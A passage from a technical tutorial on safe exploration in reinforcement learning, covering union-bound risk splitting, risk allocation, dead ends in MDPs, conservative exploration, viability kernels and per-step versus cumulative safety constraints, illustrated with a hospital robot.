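whatever the dependence between steps. If q_h never falls below some fixed positive number, the product shrinks to zero and a collision becomes practically certain. With the loose cable, q_1 is 0.001 and every later q_h is zero, so the risk stays where it was. Robots that meet new sensor noise at every encounter are more like the reviewer's picture than like the cable. But a limit of 0.1% on each step is only a ceiling, and the true risk may be far lower. The simulations of Luo and colleagues showed no safety violations, which is consistent with a low true risk but can't establish how the robots would fare over a much longer run.

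### Splitting the risk of bad data

The union bound applies to errors in estimates as well as to accidents. If a learning algorithm makes a new estimate in each of T rounds, and each estimate has at most a δ/T chance of being badly wrong, then the chance that any of them is badly wrong is at most δ. Meeting this stricter standard in each round therefore gives the algorithm confidence 1 − δ for the whole run.

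Hoeffding's inequality shows how much extra data the stricter standard needs. For n independent readings between 0 and 1, it bounds the chance that their average is off by w or more:

P(|average − true mean| ≥ w) ≤ 2e^(−2nw²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ/T and solving for n gives

n = ln(2T/δ) / (2w²)

Suppose δ is 5% and the engineers want each estimate to be within w = 0.05. A single round needs 738 readings. If the algorithm runs for 1,000 rounds and each round needs its own estimate, each estimate needs 2,120 readings, about 2.9 times as many. Over a million rounds, each estimate needs 3,501. The growth is slow because each extra reading multiplies the bound by about 0.995, so 1,382 extra readings are enough to make it 1,000 times smaller.

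Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the bound in this way in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The aim here is to make the answers more helpful while keeping m average harmlessness scores above their thresholds. In each iteration, the algorithm runs the current policy and slightly altered versions of it, and people judge the results. From these judgements it estimates 2m + 1 quantities: each score's margin above its threshold, the direction that would improve each score, and the direction that would improve helpfulness. It then changes the policy by little enough that no margin can shrink by more than half.

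Chen and colleagues apply the union bound twice. Within an iteration, each of the 2m + 1 estimates may fail with probability δ/(2m + 1), so all of them are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ. Over T iterations, the theorem guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − Tδ. One of their experiments runs for 2,000 iterations, so setting δ = 0.1% would give a useless lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1. They therefore choose an overall failure probability δ_0 and set δ = δ_0/T. For δ_0 = 5% and 2,000 iterations, δ is 0.0025%.

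This smaller δ costs little. The random part of each estimate's error is proportional to

√( (ln(2(2m + 1)/δ) + ¼) / N )

where N is the number of trajectories, or pairs of trajectories, behind the estimate. With three harmlessness limits, lowering δ from 5% to 0.0025% requires about 2.3 times as many trajectories per iteration for the same accuracy. Asking for a better final policy is far more expensive. The leading term in the total number of trajectories grows as the inverse sixth power of the shortfall in helpfulness that the engineers will accept, so halving that shortfall multiplies the term by 64.

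With probability at least 1 − δ_0 over the sampled answers and human judgements, every policy the algorithm runs during the T iterations, including the altered versions, keeps each average harmlessness score above its threshold. As in the bandit theorems, this guarantee covers only the averages, so a single answer can still be harmful.

### A total that never runs out

Dividing δ by T works only if the engineers know T in advance. If they don't, they can use a schedule of risk levels that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Khezeli and Bitar use

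δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²)

in their simulations. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the levels add up to exactly δ, however long the algorithm runs. With their choice of δ = 10%, the first round has a level of about 6.1%, the tenth about 0.061%, and the thousandth about 0.000006%. By the union bound, the chance that the algorithm ever picks an action whose average is unsafe is at most 10%.

The confidence set must widen as δ_t falls, but its radius depends on δ_t only through the square root of a logarithm. With the simulation's settings, the noise term in the radius at round 1,000 is about 44% larger than with a constant risk level of 10%. Khezeli and Bitar prove that the levels could fall much faster, at a rate of up to a constant times e^(−K√t) for any fixed K, without changing the order of their regret bound, although a larger K can increase the bound's constant factor. Algorithms with time-uniform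 confidence sets don't need the schedule.

### Splitting the risk of accidents

The arithmetic is the same for ε, the chance of an unsafe trip when the engineers know everything about the corridor. To hold ε to 1% over 1,000 stretches, they can allow a risk of 0.001% on each stretch. The robot has to behave differently to reach that level, because collecting more readings doesn't reduce this risk.

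How much the robot's behaviour must change depends on the source of the danger. In the earlier example with normally distributed distances, a 1% risk per stretch required an average distance of about 0.73 metres, and a 0.001% risk requires about 0.93 metres. The increase is small for a risk 1,000 times lower because extreme values are very rare under a normal distribution. But the engineers would have to trust that distribution more than four standard deviations from its average, where they have almost no observations. If the chance of a deviation larger than m instead falls only in proportion to 1/m², a risk 1,000 times lower requires a margin about 32 times as wide, and a hospital corridor is too narrow for that. The robot could crawl, which gives up most of the reward, but if people walk into it, even a crawling robot may not reach 0.001%, in which case no policy that makes the trip would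 meet the limit.

The summable schedule would be even stricter. With ε = 1%, it would allow the thousandth stretch a risk of about six in a billion, compared with one in 100,000 under an equal split. A learner can meet such a schedule for δ because it accumulates data, but the robot's corridor is no less crowded at stretch 1,000 than at the start.

Showing that ε is very small also takes much more data than increasing confidence. In the earlier counting test, 299 clean runs support a claim that the risk is at most 1%, with δ = 5%. Lowering δ by a factor of 1,000 raises the number of runs to 986, while lowering the claimed risk by the same factor, to 0.001%, raises it to about 300,000. If a robot's trip has 1,000 stretches, the engineers are better off testing whole trips. They need 299 clean trips, which contain about 300,000 stretches in total, but they don't have to assume that neighbouring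 stretches are independent.

The two totals also grow for different reasons. Once the engineers end the learning and fix the policy, they make no new estimates, so δ stays the same however many more stretches the robot drives, but each stretch still carries its own chance of an accident.

### Spending the risk unevenly

An equal split is simple but often wasteful. The union bound requires only that the step risks ε_1, …, ε_H add up to at most ε, so a planner can allow more risk at the steps where it brings the most benefit. Ono and colleagues call this risk allocation. Their example is a racing driver who wants to reach the finish quickly with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver leaves a narrow safety margin at the corner and a wide one elsewhere.

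The planner needs a formula that turns an allowance of risk into a distance. If the vehicle's position error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, keeping the risk at step h below ε_h requires a margin of

m_h = σ·z(ε_h)

where z(ε_h) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε_h. The planner chooses the path and the allowances together. In an early version by Ono and Williams, an upper stage adjusts the allocation while a lower stage finds the best sequence of controls for it. When the safe region has no obstacles in the middle and the timetable is fixed, the combined problem is convex, so standard software can solve it efficiently.

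For the hospital robot, let σ be 0.1 metres and the risk limit be 1% for a trip of 100 stretches. An equal split allows 0.01% per stretch and requires a margin of 0.37 metres everywhere. Suppose ten of the stretches run past the lifts, where the corridor is narrow and every extra centimetre of margin slows the robot. The engineers can allow 0.09% on each of those ten and share the remaining 0.1% equally among the other 90. The margin by the lifts falls to 0.31 metres, and the margin elsewhere rises to 0.42 metres, where there is plenty of room. The union bound still guarantees a risk of at most 1% for the trip.

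According to Ono and colleagues, two research groups, one of which included Blackmore, applied Boole's inequality to such problems in 2006 and split the allowed risk evenly. Letting the shares vary removed much of the resulting waste. The method is still in use. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) starts from the same inequality and lets the individual risks vary as long as their sum stays within the limit.

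Ono and colleagues also let users set separate limits for different kinds of failure. In one example, a small passenger aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford via a scenic area. The passengers accept up to a 1% chance of failing to follow the planned route on time, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. A single limit on the total chance of failure would let the planner accept a higher risk of entering a storm in return for a lower risk of missing the scenic area.

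Risk allocation can't correct the double counting in the union bound. With the loose cable, a 100-stretch trip has a true risk of 0.1%, but the step risks add up to 10% however the planner sets the allowances. To satisfy a 1% limit on the sum, the engineers would have to make the cable ten times more reliable, even though the trip's true risk is already a tenth of the limit.

A different difficulty arises in model predictive control, where the controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again. Cordiano and colleagues note that even if each plan meets its own chance constraint, the risk of the path the system actually follows is hard to assess. Suppose the robot plans ten stretches ahead and each plan is allowed a total risk of 1%. A plan may put the whole 1% on its first stretch. After driving that stretch, the robot makes a new plan with a new allowance of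 1%. If this happened on all 100 stretches and the failures were independent, the trip would have a 63% chance of being unsafe, even though every plan met its limit.

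## What changes when actions affect later states

In a bandit, the robot's earlier actions don't affect the current round. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, point out that SafeOpt relies on this, since it can at any time try any action it has certified. In an MDP, they add, the robot has to travel to a state before it can try anything there, so a safe state is of little use if the robot can't enter and leave it safely. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, represent the difference with a graph that has an arrow from one decision to another if the second can follow the first. The graph for a bandit has arrows between all pairs of decisions, while many of those arrows are missing in the graph for an MDP.

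### A dead end in four states

Suppose the hospital robot can reach the ward by a corridor or by a steep ramp. It is too heavy to stop on the ramp, and there is a busy crossing at the bottom.

| State | Average distance to nearest person | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 2 metres | Take the corridor (to the ward) or the ramp (to the ramp) |
| Ward | 1 metre | Wait (stay in the ward) |
| Ramp | 3 metres | Brake or coast (both lead to the crossing) |
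| Crossing | 0.2 metres | Wait (stay at the crossing) |

The engineers apply the bandit rule separately in each state. The rule certifies an action if the average distance in the next state is at least 0.50 metres. In the lobby, it certifies both actions, and the robot takes the ramp because it is faster. On the ramp, the rule certifies neither action, but the robot can't stay where it is.

None of the estimates was wrong. The ramp is a safe place, and more data would only confirm this, so a smaller δ would not have prevented the accident. The bandit theorem guarantees that every certified action is safe on average, but not that a certified action will always be available.

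A dead end can also come several steps before the unsafe state. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) gives an example in which an action at step 3 meets that step's limit but leads to an unsafe state at step 5, whatever the learner does at step 4. Shi and colleagues note that a learner can treat each step separately if only actions can be unsafe, but not if states can be unsafe too.

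### Four versions of the conservative constraint

Bad states also cause problems for conservative algorithms, which keep their running total of reward close to that of a default. In the earlier bandit example, the required total grew by 0.45 per round, and the default action earned more than that on average. If a collision puts the robot out of service, the default earns nothing from then on. The required total keeps growing, so a surplus of 45 would be gone after 100 steps.

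*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) considers four ways to state the conservative constraint for an MDP. Each compares the learner with a baseline policy π_b, which replaces the default action.

One option is to replace each action's mean reward with the gain of the policy in use. The gain g(π) is the average reward per step that π earns in the long run:

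g(π_1) + … + g(π_t) ≥ (1 − α)·t·g(π_b) for every t

However, a policy may take a long time to reach its long-run average reward. If a new policy first sends the robot on a 200-step journey with no reward and then earns 1 per step, its gain is 1 from the start. The condition therefore holds throughout the journey, even though by step 200 the robot has earned nothing and the baseline would have earned about 100.

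Comparing the rewards actually received would avoid this:

r_1 + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α)(r_1^b + … + r_t^b) for every t

where r_i^b is the baseline's reward at step i. No algorithm can guarantee this condition, because even the optimal policy may have bad luck. Suppose the optimal policy earns 1 with probability 0.6 at each step and 0 otherwise, while the baseline earns 1 with probability 0.5, independently. There is a 20% chance that the optimal policy earns 0 on the first step and the baseline earns 1, which already violates the condition.

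To allow for random variation, the condition would need a slack of order √t. In this example, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of 7 after 100 steps and 70 after 10,000. Garcelon and colleagues object that the condition would become looser over time. The slack per step shrinks from 0.07 to 0.007, but a company with a fixed reserve has to cover the total.

Taking expectations on both sides removes the luck:

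E[r_1 + … + r_t under the learning algorithm] ≥ (1 − α)·E[r_1 + … + r_t under π_b] for every t

This condition correctly accounts for the states that the learner's actions lead to, but the learner can't check it. The left-hand side is an average over many complete runs of the learning algorithm, each with different data and policies, and the learner sees only one run. It could simulate the others in an estimated model of the MDP, but small errors in the model add up over t steps. For example, if the model's error shrinks as 1/√t, the error in the simulated total still grows as √t.

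Garcelon and colleagues therefore adopt a conditional expectation. They take the sequence of policies that the learner has actually used, μ_t = (π_1, …, π_t), and treat it as if it had been fixed in advance:

E[r_1 + … + r_t | μ_t] ≥ (1 − α)·E[r_1 + … + r_t | π_b] for every t

The learner can check this condition because it knows which policies it used and can put a lower bound on their average reward. Since μ_t depends on the data, the condition can hold only with high probability.

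The condition requires that the sequence of policies chosen so far would, on average over many runs, earn at least a share 1 − α of what the baseline earns. It no longer guarantees anything about the rewards received in the actual run. The condition can hold even when the robot is stuck in a state where it earns almost nothing, because the same policies would usually have led somewhere better. It also does not account for the rewards' influence on the choice of policies.

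### CUCRL2

Garcelon and colleagues enforce the conditional version with CUCRL2, which adds a safety check to UCRL2, a standard algorithm for learning in an MDP without resets. CUCRL2 works in phases and follows a single policy throughout each one.

At the start of a phase, CUCRL2 forms a confidence set of all the MDPs that fit the data so far. Its candidate is the policy UCRL2 would use, which has the highest gain in the most favourable of these MDPs. It then calculates a pessimistic gain for the candidate from the least favourable MDP in the set. It adds up lower bounds on the expected rewards of all the policies used so far and of the candidate, assuming the phase lasts as long as it could. If the sum is high enough compared with the baseline, CUCRL2 uses the candidate for that phase, and otherwise it uses the baseline.

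The lower bounds have to allow for a policy's early rewards differing from its long-run average. For a policy with gain g, meaning its long-run average reward per step, the expected total reward over t steps differs from t·g by at most the span of the policy's bias function, a constant that measures how much the starting state can affect the expected total. In an inventory problem that Garcelon and colleagues simulate, the baseline has a gain of 0.565 and a span of 0.651, so its expected total over 1,000 steps is within 0.651 of 565.

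With high probability, CUCRL2 meets the conditional constraint at every step up to T, and its regret is of order √T, like that of UCRL2. In the inventory simulations, which lasted 70,000 steps, it always satisfied the constraint, while UCRL2 often violated it early on. However, the bound for CUCRL2 allows on the order of √T baseline steps, whereas Conservative UCB needs only a constant number of default rounds in a bandit.

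The guarantee also assumes that the MDP is ergodic, which here means that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, so there are no dead ends. CUCRL2 can handle a state that is bad for a while, but its theorem doesn't cover the hospital with the ramp, because a robot at the crossing never gets back to the lobby. UCRL2 requires only that, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other. CUCRL2 requires more because it needs a lower bound on the reward of the policies it has used, and these may take a long time to leave a bad state. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether the stronger assumption is necessary.

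The problem becomes much easier if the run restarts from the same state every H steps. Each policy π then has a single number V(π), its expected reward per episode, just as a bandit action has a mean reward. The constraint becomes

V(π_1) + … + V(π_k) ≥ (1 − α)·k·V(π_b) for every episode k

and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically. As in a bandit, the learner can build up a surplus in early episodes and spend it on poor policies later. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, rule this out by requiring V(π_k) ≥ γ in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ for all episodes together. Their algorithm, StepMix, mixes the baseline with a more adventurous policy, in proportions that keep the lower bound above γ. The constraint still concerns only the expected reward of an episode.

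### Keeping a way back

A conservative constraint on reward does not remove dead ends, so the learner needs a rule that keeps it out of them. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) supposes that engineers recall a robot at a random time. An exploration policy is safe at level p if some return policy would then bring the robot back to its home state with probability at least p. For example, a helicopter that is learning to fly can probably land safely whenever the experiment ends.

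Their p averages over both the engineers' beliefs about the MDP and chance events, so it combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in one number. The calculation must still treat the two differently. Suppose a door on the way back either always opens or never opens, and the engineers think each is equally likely. If they average the two possibilities, they get a door that opens half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get through. Under their actual beliefs, the robot has a 50% chance of being stuck for good. Moldovan and Abbeel use a small MDP with this structure to show that planning with average transition probabilities can make an unsafe policy look safe.

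A return policy also can't depend on information the robot lacks. In another of the paper's examples, there is always a way back through one of two states, but the robot doesn't know which one. A return policy exists for each case, but no single policy works in both.

They also argue that safety belongs to policies, not to states or actions. If an action has a 1% chance of trapping the robot, a policy that uses it once meets a 95% safety requirement, but a policy that uses it 100 times leaves the robot free with a probability of only about 37%. Labeling the action safe or unsafe can't distinguish these two policies. This difficulty arises because the limit tolerates some risk. With zero tolerance, even one use would violate the limit.

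Deciding whether any policy meets the required probability of return is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore constrain a lower bound on that probability, which they can compute by solving two MDPs, one for returning and one for exploring. Every policy that satisfies this constraint is safe, but the constraint also excludes some safe policies.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined the idea of a way back with SafeOpt. They assume that transitions are deterministic and that the robot knows them, so only the safety of each state is unknown. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the robot enter a new state only if it meets three requirements:

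- The lower confidence bounds and the Lipschitz constant certify the state as safe, as in SafeOpt.
- The robot can reach it in one step from the current safe set.
- The robot can return from it to the current safe set through certified states.

The ramp meets the first two requirements but fails the last, because the only way off it is through the crossing. SafeMDP repeatedly picks the most uncertain state whose measurement could enlarge the safe set, sends the robot there by the shortest safe path, and takes a reading. With probability at least 1 − δ over the noise in the readings, the robot visits only safe states, and after finitely many readings the algorithm has identified, to a chosen accuracy, the whole region it can safely explore.

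Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on height data from Mars. Their simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and the area contained a crater that it could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without entering the crater. A version that did not require a way back soon got stuck. Another version required a way back but ignored the slopes, so it treated every square as reachable, crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. But these runs used confidence intervals narrower than the theorem requires, intended to provide safety in each iteration rather than in all iterations together.

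### Staying safe without returning

Requiring a way back can be stricter than necessary. Suppose a one-way door leads from the lobby to a quiet courtyard with a charging point. The robot can't return, but it can stay safely in the courtyard indefinitely. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) distinguishes between states from which a system can reach a target set and states from which it can avoid failure indefinitely. The latter form the viability kernel, which includes the courtyard. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) describes the kernel as the largest safe set, because a system that leaves it will fail in finite time.

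If the engineers know the transitions, they can find the kernel by working backwards. Let K_0 be the set of states that are safe now. Then K_(k+1) consists of the states in K_k from which some action is certain to lead to a state in K_k. From any state in K_k, the robot can therefore stay safe for at least k more steps. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that these shrinking sets converge to the largest controlled invariant set within K_0, which is the largest set of safe states that a suitable policy can keep the system in for ever.

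In the four-state example, K_0 contains the lobby, the ward and the ramp. K_1 excludes the ramp because both of its actions lead to the crossing, but keeps the lobby because the corridor leads to the ward. K_2 equals K_1, so the calculation is complete. The robot must stay in the lobby or the ward, so the corridor is the only permitted action in the lobby.

A planner can miss a problem if it doesn't look enough steps ahead. If the ramp were ten steps long, a planner that looked only ten steps ahead from the lobby would detect no problem with taking it, because the robot would reach the crossing on the eleventh step.

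Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, use the same backward calculation for random transitions and a fixed horizon. An action is safe if its mean cost is within the limit and every state it could lead to, however unlikely, is safe. If the robot had a one-in-a-million chance of slipping from the corridor onto the ramp, the corridor would no longer be a safe action, and the lobby would have no safe actions left. In systems where almost any transition has a small chance of happening, the safe set may be empty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only a high probability of avoiding failure over a finite horizon, which gets around this problem but again allows some risk.

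When the engineers don't know the transitions exactly, they can still find an invariant set, though a smaller one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses a model that gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. A "feasible zone" is a set of safe state-action pairs whose possible next states each have an action in the zone. For example, if the engineers know only that the robot needs between 1 and 2 metres to stop, the zone must leave 2 metres. Tests inside the zone might narrow the range to between 1.2 and 1.5 metres. The zone can then grow, which lets the robot collect data in new places.

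Yang and colleagues prove that alternating between these two steps leads to an equilibrium at which neither the zone nor the model can improve further. They also prove that the zone can't grow unless data from inside it provide information about the transitions outside it, which requires some assumption of continuity. The zone is guaranteed to be safe only if the model's sets always contain the true next state, so it isn't safe if the robot actually needs 2.5 metres to stop.

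### When the bandit guarantee carries over

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the learner can't tell which is which without trying one. Most theories of learning avoid the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake.

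The simplest way to keep the bandit guarantee is to treat a whole policy as one action. When Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned their quadrotor, each choice of controller settings was a bandit action, and its safety value covered a whole flight. Dead ends within the flight therefore lower the safety value of the settings that lead to them. This works if every run starts from the same conditions, so that one flight does not affect the next.

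The per-step guarantee also carries over if the learner knows a safe action in every state it can reach. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) assumes a known safe action in every state, with a known cost strictly below the limit. As in Safe-LUCB, the learner forms a set of certified actions, here one set for each state, and no set is ever empty. With high probability, every action it takes has a mean cost within the limit. A slow robot on a level floor could stop and wait as its safe action, but no safe action exists on the ramp.

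If some states have no safe action, the learner must know enough about the transitions to avoid those states. Known deterministic transitions are sufficient, as SafeMDP shows. Murali and colleagues' algorithm makes the same assumption and keeps the robot safe at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. It replaces the Gaussian process with an estimator that is much faster to update. In their tests, it found nearly three times as many safe states as the older method, with no violations.

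Transitions can also be random if the learner knows which next states are possible, even if it doesn't know their probabilities. Shi and colleagues assume this knowledge and a starting policy known to be safe. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and permits an action only if all its possible next states are certified. With probability at least 1 − p over the data, every transition in every episode is within the limit, so the guarantee covers each state the robot enters and not only an average over them.

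The learner needs a correct list of possible next states. If the list wrongly includes an unsafe state, the learner may never try the best action. If the list omits an unsafe state, the learner may end up in it.

Plaut and colleagues replace this prior knowledge with a mentor that the learner can ask what to do in unfamiliar states. They assume that the learner can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. Under further standard assumptions, the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often, even though some mistakes are irreversible.

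Algorithms that assume less give weaker safety guarantees. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) does not require the learner to know any safe actions in advance. Its algorithm does not avoid all violations, and the bound on their total size grows as √K over K episodes. Zuo and colleagues assume only that some safe policy exists from the starting state, and their worst-case bound also grows as √K, up to logarithmic factors. In the four-state example, such a learner may have to go down the ramp to learn where it leads.

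## The case for safety at every step

The main argument for a limit at every step is that safe behaviour at other times does not make up for some harms. If the hospital robot knocks over one patient, having kept two metres away from ninety-nine others does not help that patient. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of planetary exploration, where a single violation may be catastrophic, so safety on average is not enough for a Mars rover. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) points out that a car can't run on fuel it has only in expectation, or on fuel it will take in later.

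A policy can also meet an average limit by shifting risk from some runs to others. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, trained policies to balance a simulated double pendulum under a limit on safety cost. Two standard algorithms that limit the average cost met the limit on average, but their policies prioritized performance from some starting positions and safety from others, so the cost varied widely between runs. In the hospital, such a policy could shift risk from patients on one route to patients on another.

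A step limit also has a practical advantage, because a system can check it while it runs. MASE, the algorithm of Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, estimates the cost μ(s, a) of each action before every step, along with a margin Γ(s, a) for the uncertainty in that estimate. It permits an action only if

μ(s, a) + Γ(s, a) ≤ b_h

where b_h is the limit at step h. With a limit of 0.35, an action with an estimated cost of 0.2 passes if its margin is 0.1 but not if its margin is 0.2. MASE needs to know b_h only when step h arrives, so the limit can change during a trip, for example when the robot enters a children's ward.

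Engineers can tell from a single unsafe step that a robot has violated a ban on unsafe steps, but they can't tell from one trip whether its policy meets a limit on an expected total. Suppose the limit is E[C] ≤ 0.5 and the robot has three unsafe steps on one trip. This could be bad luck under a policy that meets the limit or typical of a policy that doesn't, and the engineers would need many more trips to find out.

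### A proof that covers every step

If each step had its own chance of failure, limiting that chance at every step could still leave failure likely over a long run, because small risks add up. Murali and colleagues avoid this with a proof in which the safety of every step depends on a single random event. Their robot knows exactly where each action leads. Each state s has a fixed safety value g(s), which must be at least h, and the robot learns about g from noisy readings. For the hospital robot, the states could be squares on a floor plan and g(s) the clearance in metres at square s.

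The proof first constructs the random event. The algorithm estimates g(s) by averaging the readings taken within a distance λ of s, and its confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by

β_t(s) = Lλ + noise term

The Lλ term allows for differences between neighbouring squares, where L is the known limit on how steeply g can change. The noise term shrinks as readings accumulate nearby. For a single state, a known inequality ensures that the interval is correct at all times simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ′, for any chosen δ′. The algorithm estimates both safety and reward in each of |S| states, so Murali and colleagues set δ′ = δ/(2|S|). By the union bound, all the intervals are then correct at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,600 states and δ = 5%, this makes the noise term at most about 1.9 times as wide as it would be for a single interval.

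The rest of the proof is an induction that assumes this event has occurred. The seed states are safe by assumption. Now suppose that every state certified so far is safe. Like SafeOpt, the algorithm adds a new state s only if some certified state s′ satisfies

ℓ_t(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h

where ℓ_t(s′) is the lower end of the interval at s′. Since the interval is correct, g(s′) is at least ℓ_t(s′). Since g can't change faster than L allows,

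g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ ℓ_t(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h

The robot moves only between states certified as safe, and each move takes it to the intended state, so every state it visits is safe.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the errors in the readings, the robot never enters an unsafe state, however long it runs. The chance of failure doesn't grow with the number of steps because only the readings are random, and one event covers all of them. The aleatoric risk ε is zero by assumption. If a passing trolley could push the robot into the next square, the induction would no longer guarantee its safety.

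The algorithm's guarantee on reward is much looser. After a finite exploration phase, the policy's total discounted reward is within 2β̄/(1 − γ) of the best safe policy's, where β̄ is a target accuracy that must be larger than Lλ. In the experiments, L was 0.08, λ was 1 and γ was 0.99, so the guarantee allowed a shortfall of more than 16, compared with a largest possible total of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

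Murali and colleagues used the same L, 0.08, for randomly generated maps and for Martian terrain, so the theorem covers the Mars runs only if the safety value changes no faster than that there. Their algorithm had no violations on that terrain, while the older method they compared it with had one.

### Forbidding violations or limiting their total

When transitions are random or unknown, the guarantee depends on the information the learner starts with. Some algorithms guarantee no violations during learning, while others only limit the total size of the violations.

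| Work | What the learner knows or assumes | Promise during learning, with high probability |
|---|---|---|
| Murali and colleagues | Exact transitions, some safe states, a limit on slope | No unsafe state |
| Amani and colleagues | A safe action in every state | No action with a mean cost above the limit |
| Shi and colleagues | A safe starting policy and all possible next states | No transition with a cost above the limit |
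| *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* | Every state has some safe action, but the learner doesn't know which | The total excess grows at most as √K |
| Zuo and colleagues | Some safe policy exists, but the learner doesn't know which | The total excess grows at most as √K, and more slowly in easier cases |

The 2021 algorithm of Amani and colleagues has regret of order κ√(d³H³T), apart from logarithmic factors. T is the total number of actions, H is the number of steps in each episode, d is the number of features that describe a state and action, and κ is a constant that depends on the safety constraint. This nearly matches the regret of comparable algorithms without a safety constraint. If the cost of the safe action is unknown, the algorithm has to play that action at least 16·log(K)/gap² times to estimate it, where K is the number of episodes and the gap is how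 far the cost is below the limit. With a million episodes and a gap of 0.1, this is about 22,000 times.

The proof also requires "star convex" sets of actions, which means that the learner can move gradually from the safe action towards any other. A robot meets this requirement if its speed can vary continuously, but not if it has only two gears. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) covers non-convex cases and also assumes known safe actions.

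Unsafe states make the problem harder. Shi and colleagues note that in the linear model of Amani and colleagues, every state can eventually be reached from every other, so no algorithm could avoid an unsafe state. They instead use a model in which some transitions are impossible. Their algorithm stays on certified paths, which limits its exploration, so it adds bonuses that favour uncertain transitions and uncertain parts of the graph before and after each step. Its regret is of order dH³√(dK)/Δ_c, where Δ_c is a parameter of the safety constraint. They also prove a lower bound on regret of order H/Δ_c², so every algorithm has high regret when Δ_c is very small.

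A learner that knows no safe action can't avoid violations, since even its first action may be unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* therefore bounds their total size:

Violation(K) = sum over all steps of max(c_h(s, a) − τ, 0)

where c_h(s, a) is the action's mean cost and τ is the limit. A safe step can't cancel an unsafe one in this sum. The algorithm explores aggressively at the start, so that it learns early which actions to avoid. For linear costs, its total violation is of order H√(dK), and no algorithm can guarantee an order below √(HK). Its regret grows at the same rate as that of Amani and colleagues. In this comparison, knowing a safe action prevents violations but doesn't improve the rate at which regret grows.

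Zuo and colleagues give bounds that adapt to the difficulty of the problem. Their algorithm, SVAE, allows an action until the data show that it is unsafe, whereas SafeOpt and its successors exclude an action until the data show that it is safe. With high probability SVAE never excludes a safe action, but it may have to try unsafe ones.

For S states and A actions, SVAE's total violation is of order

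H√(SAK) + S²AH²

apart from logarithmic factors. If every action over the limit exceeds it by at least Δ, the total is only of order SAH/Δ + S²AH². Consider a problem with four states, two actions and three steps per episode, and ignore constants and logarithms. Over a million episodes, the general bound is about 8,800. With Δ = 0.1, it falls to 528 and hardly grows with further episodes. A total of 528 could still represent up to 5,280 unsafe actions, each over the limit by 0.1.

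With high probability over the learning process, the excesses in K episodes add up to no more than the bound. This doesn't guarantee that any particular episode is safe.

Zuo and colleagues also calculate how many tries it takes to recognise an unsafe action. If the action's mean cost is 0.1 over the limit, it takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 tries. If the action itself is within the limit but once in 1,000 tries leads to a state whose only action is 0.1 over, it takes on the order of 100,000. They prove that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable.

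A safety constraint can also make rewards easier to learn. For example, if it rules out a route through a busy hall, the remaining routes may have more predictable travel times. SVAE's regret bound has one term for the variance of the total reward under safe policies and another for the difficulty of recognising unsafe actions. The first term vanishes if the total reward is predictable under every safe policy, but the second can remain.

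### A budget as part of the state

Some harms build up over a run, such as wear on a motor, so a fixed limit on each step doesn't suit them. An almost-sure limit on the total, P(C ≤ d) = 1, suits them better. Sootla and colleagues convert this limit into a condition on every step by making the remaining budget part of the state. If z_t is the remaining budget before step t, then

z_0 = d and z_(t+1) = z_t − c_t

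and the constraint becomes z_t ≥ 0 at all times. If later costs are discounted by γ, the update is (z_t − c_t)/γ, because the same budget covers more of a cost that counts for less.

The two constraints are equivalent because costs are never negative. A trip that has gone over budget can't get back under it, so one that ends within budget was within it throughout. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues express the same result as a per-step limit with a moving threshold, where the cost of each step may not exceed the remaining budget.

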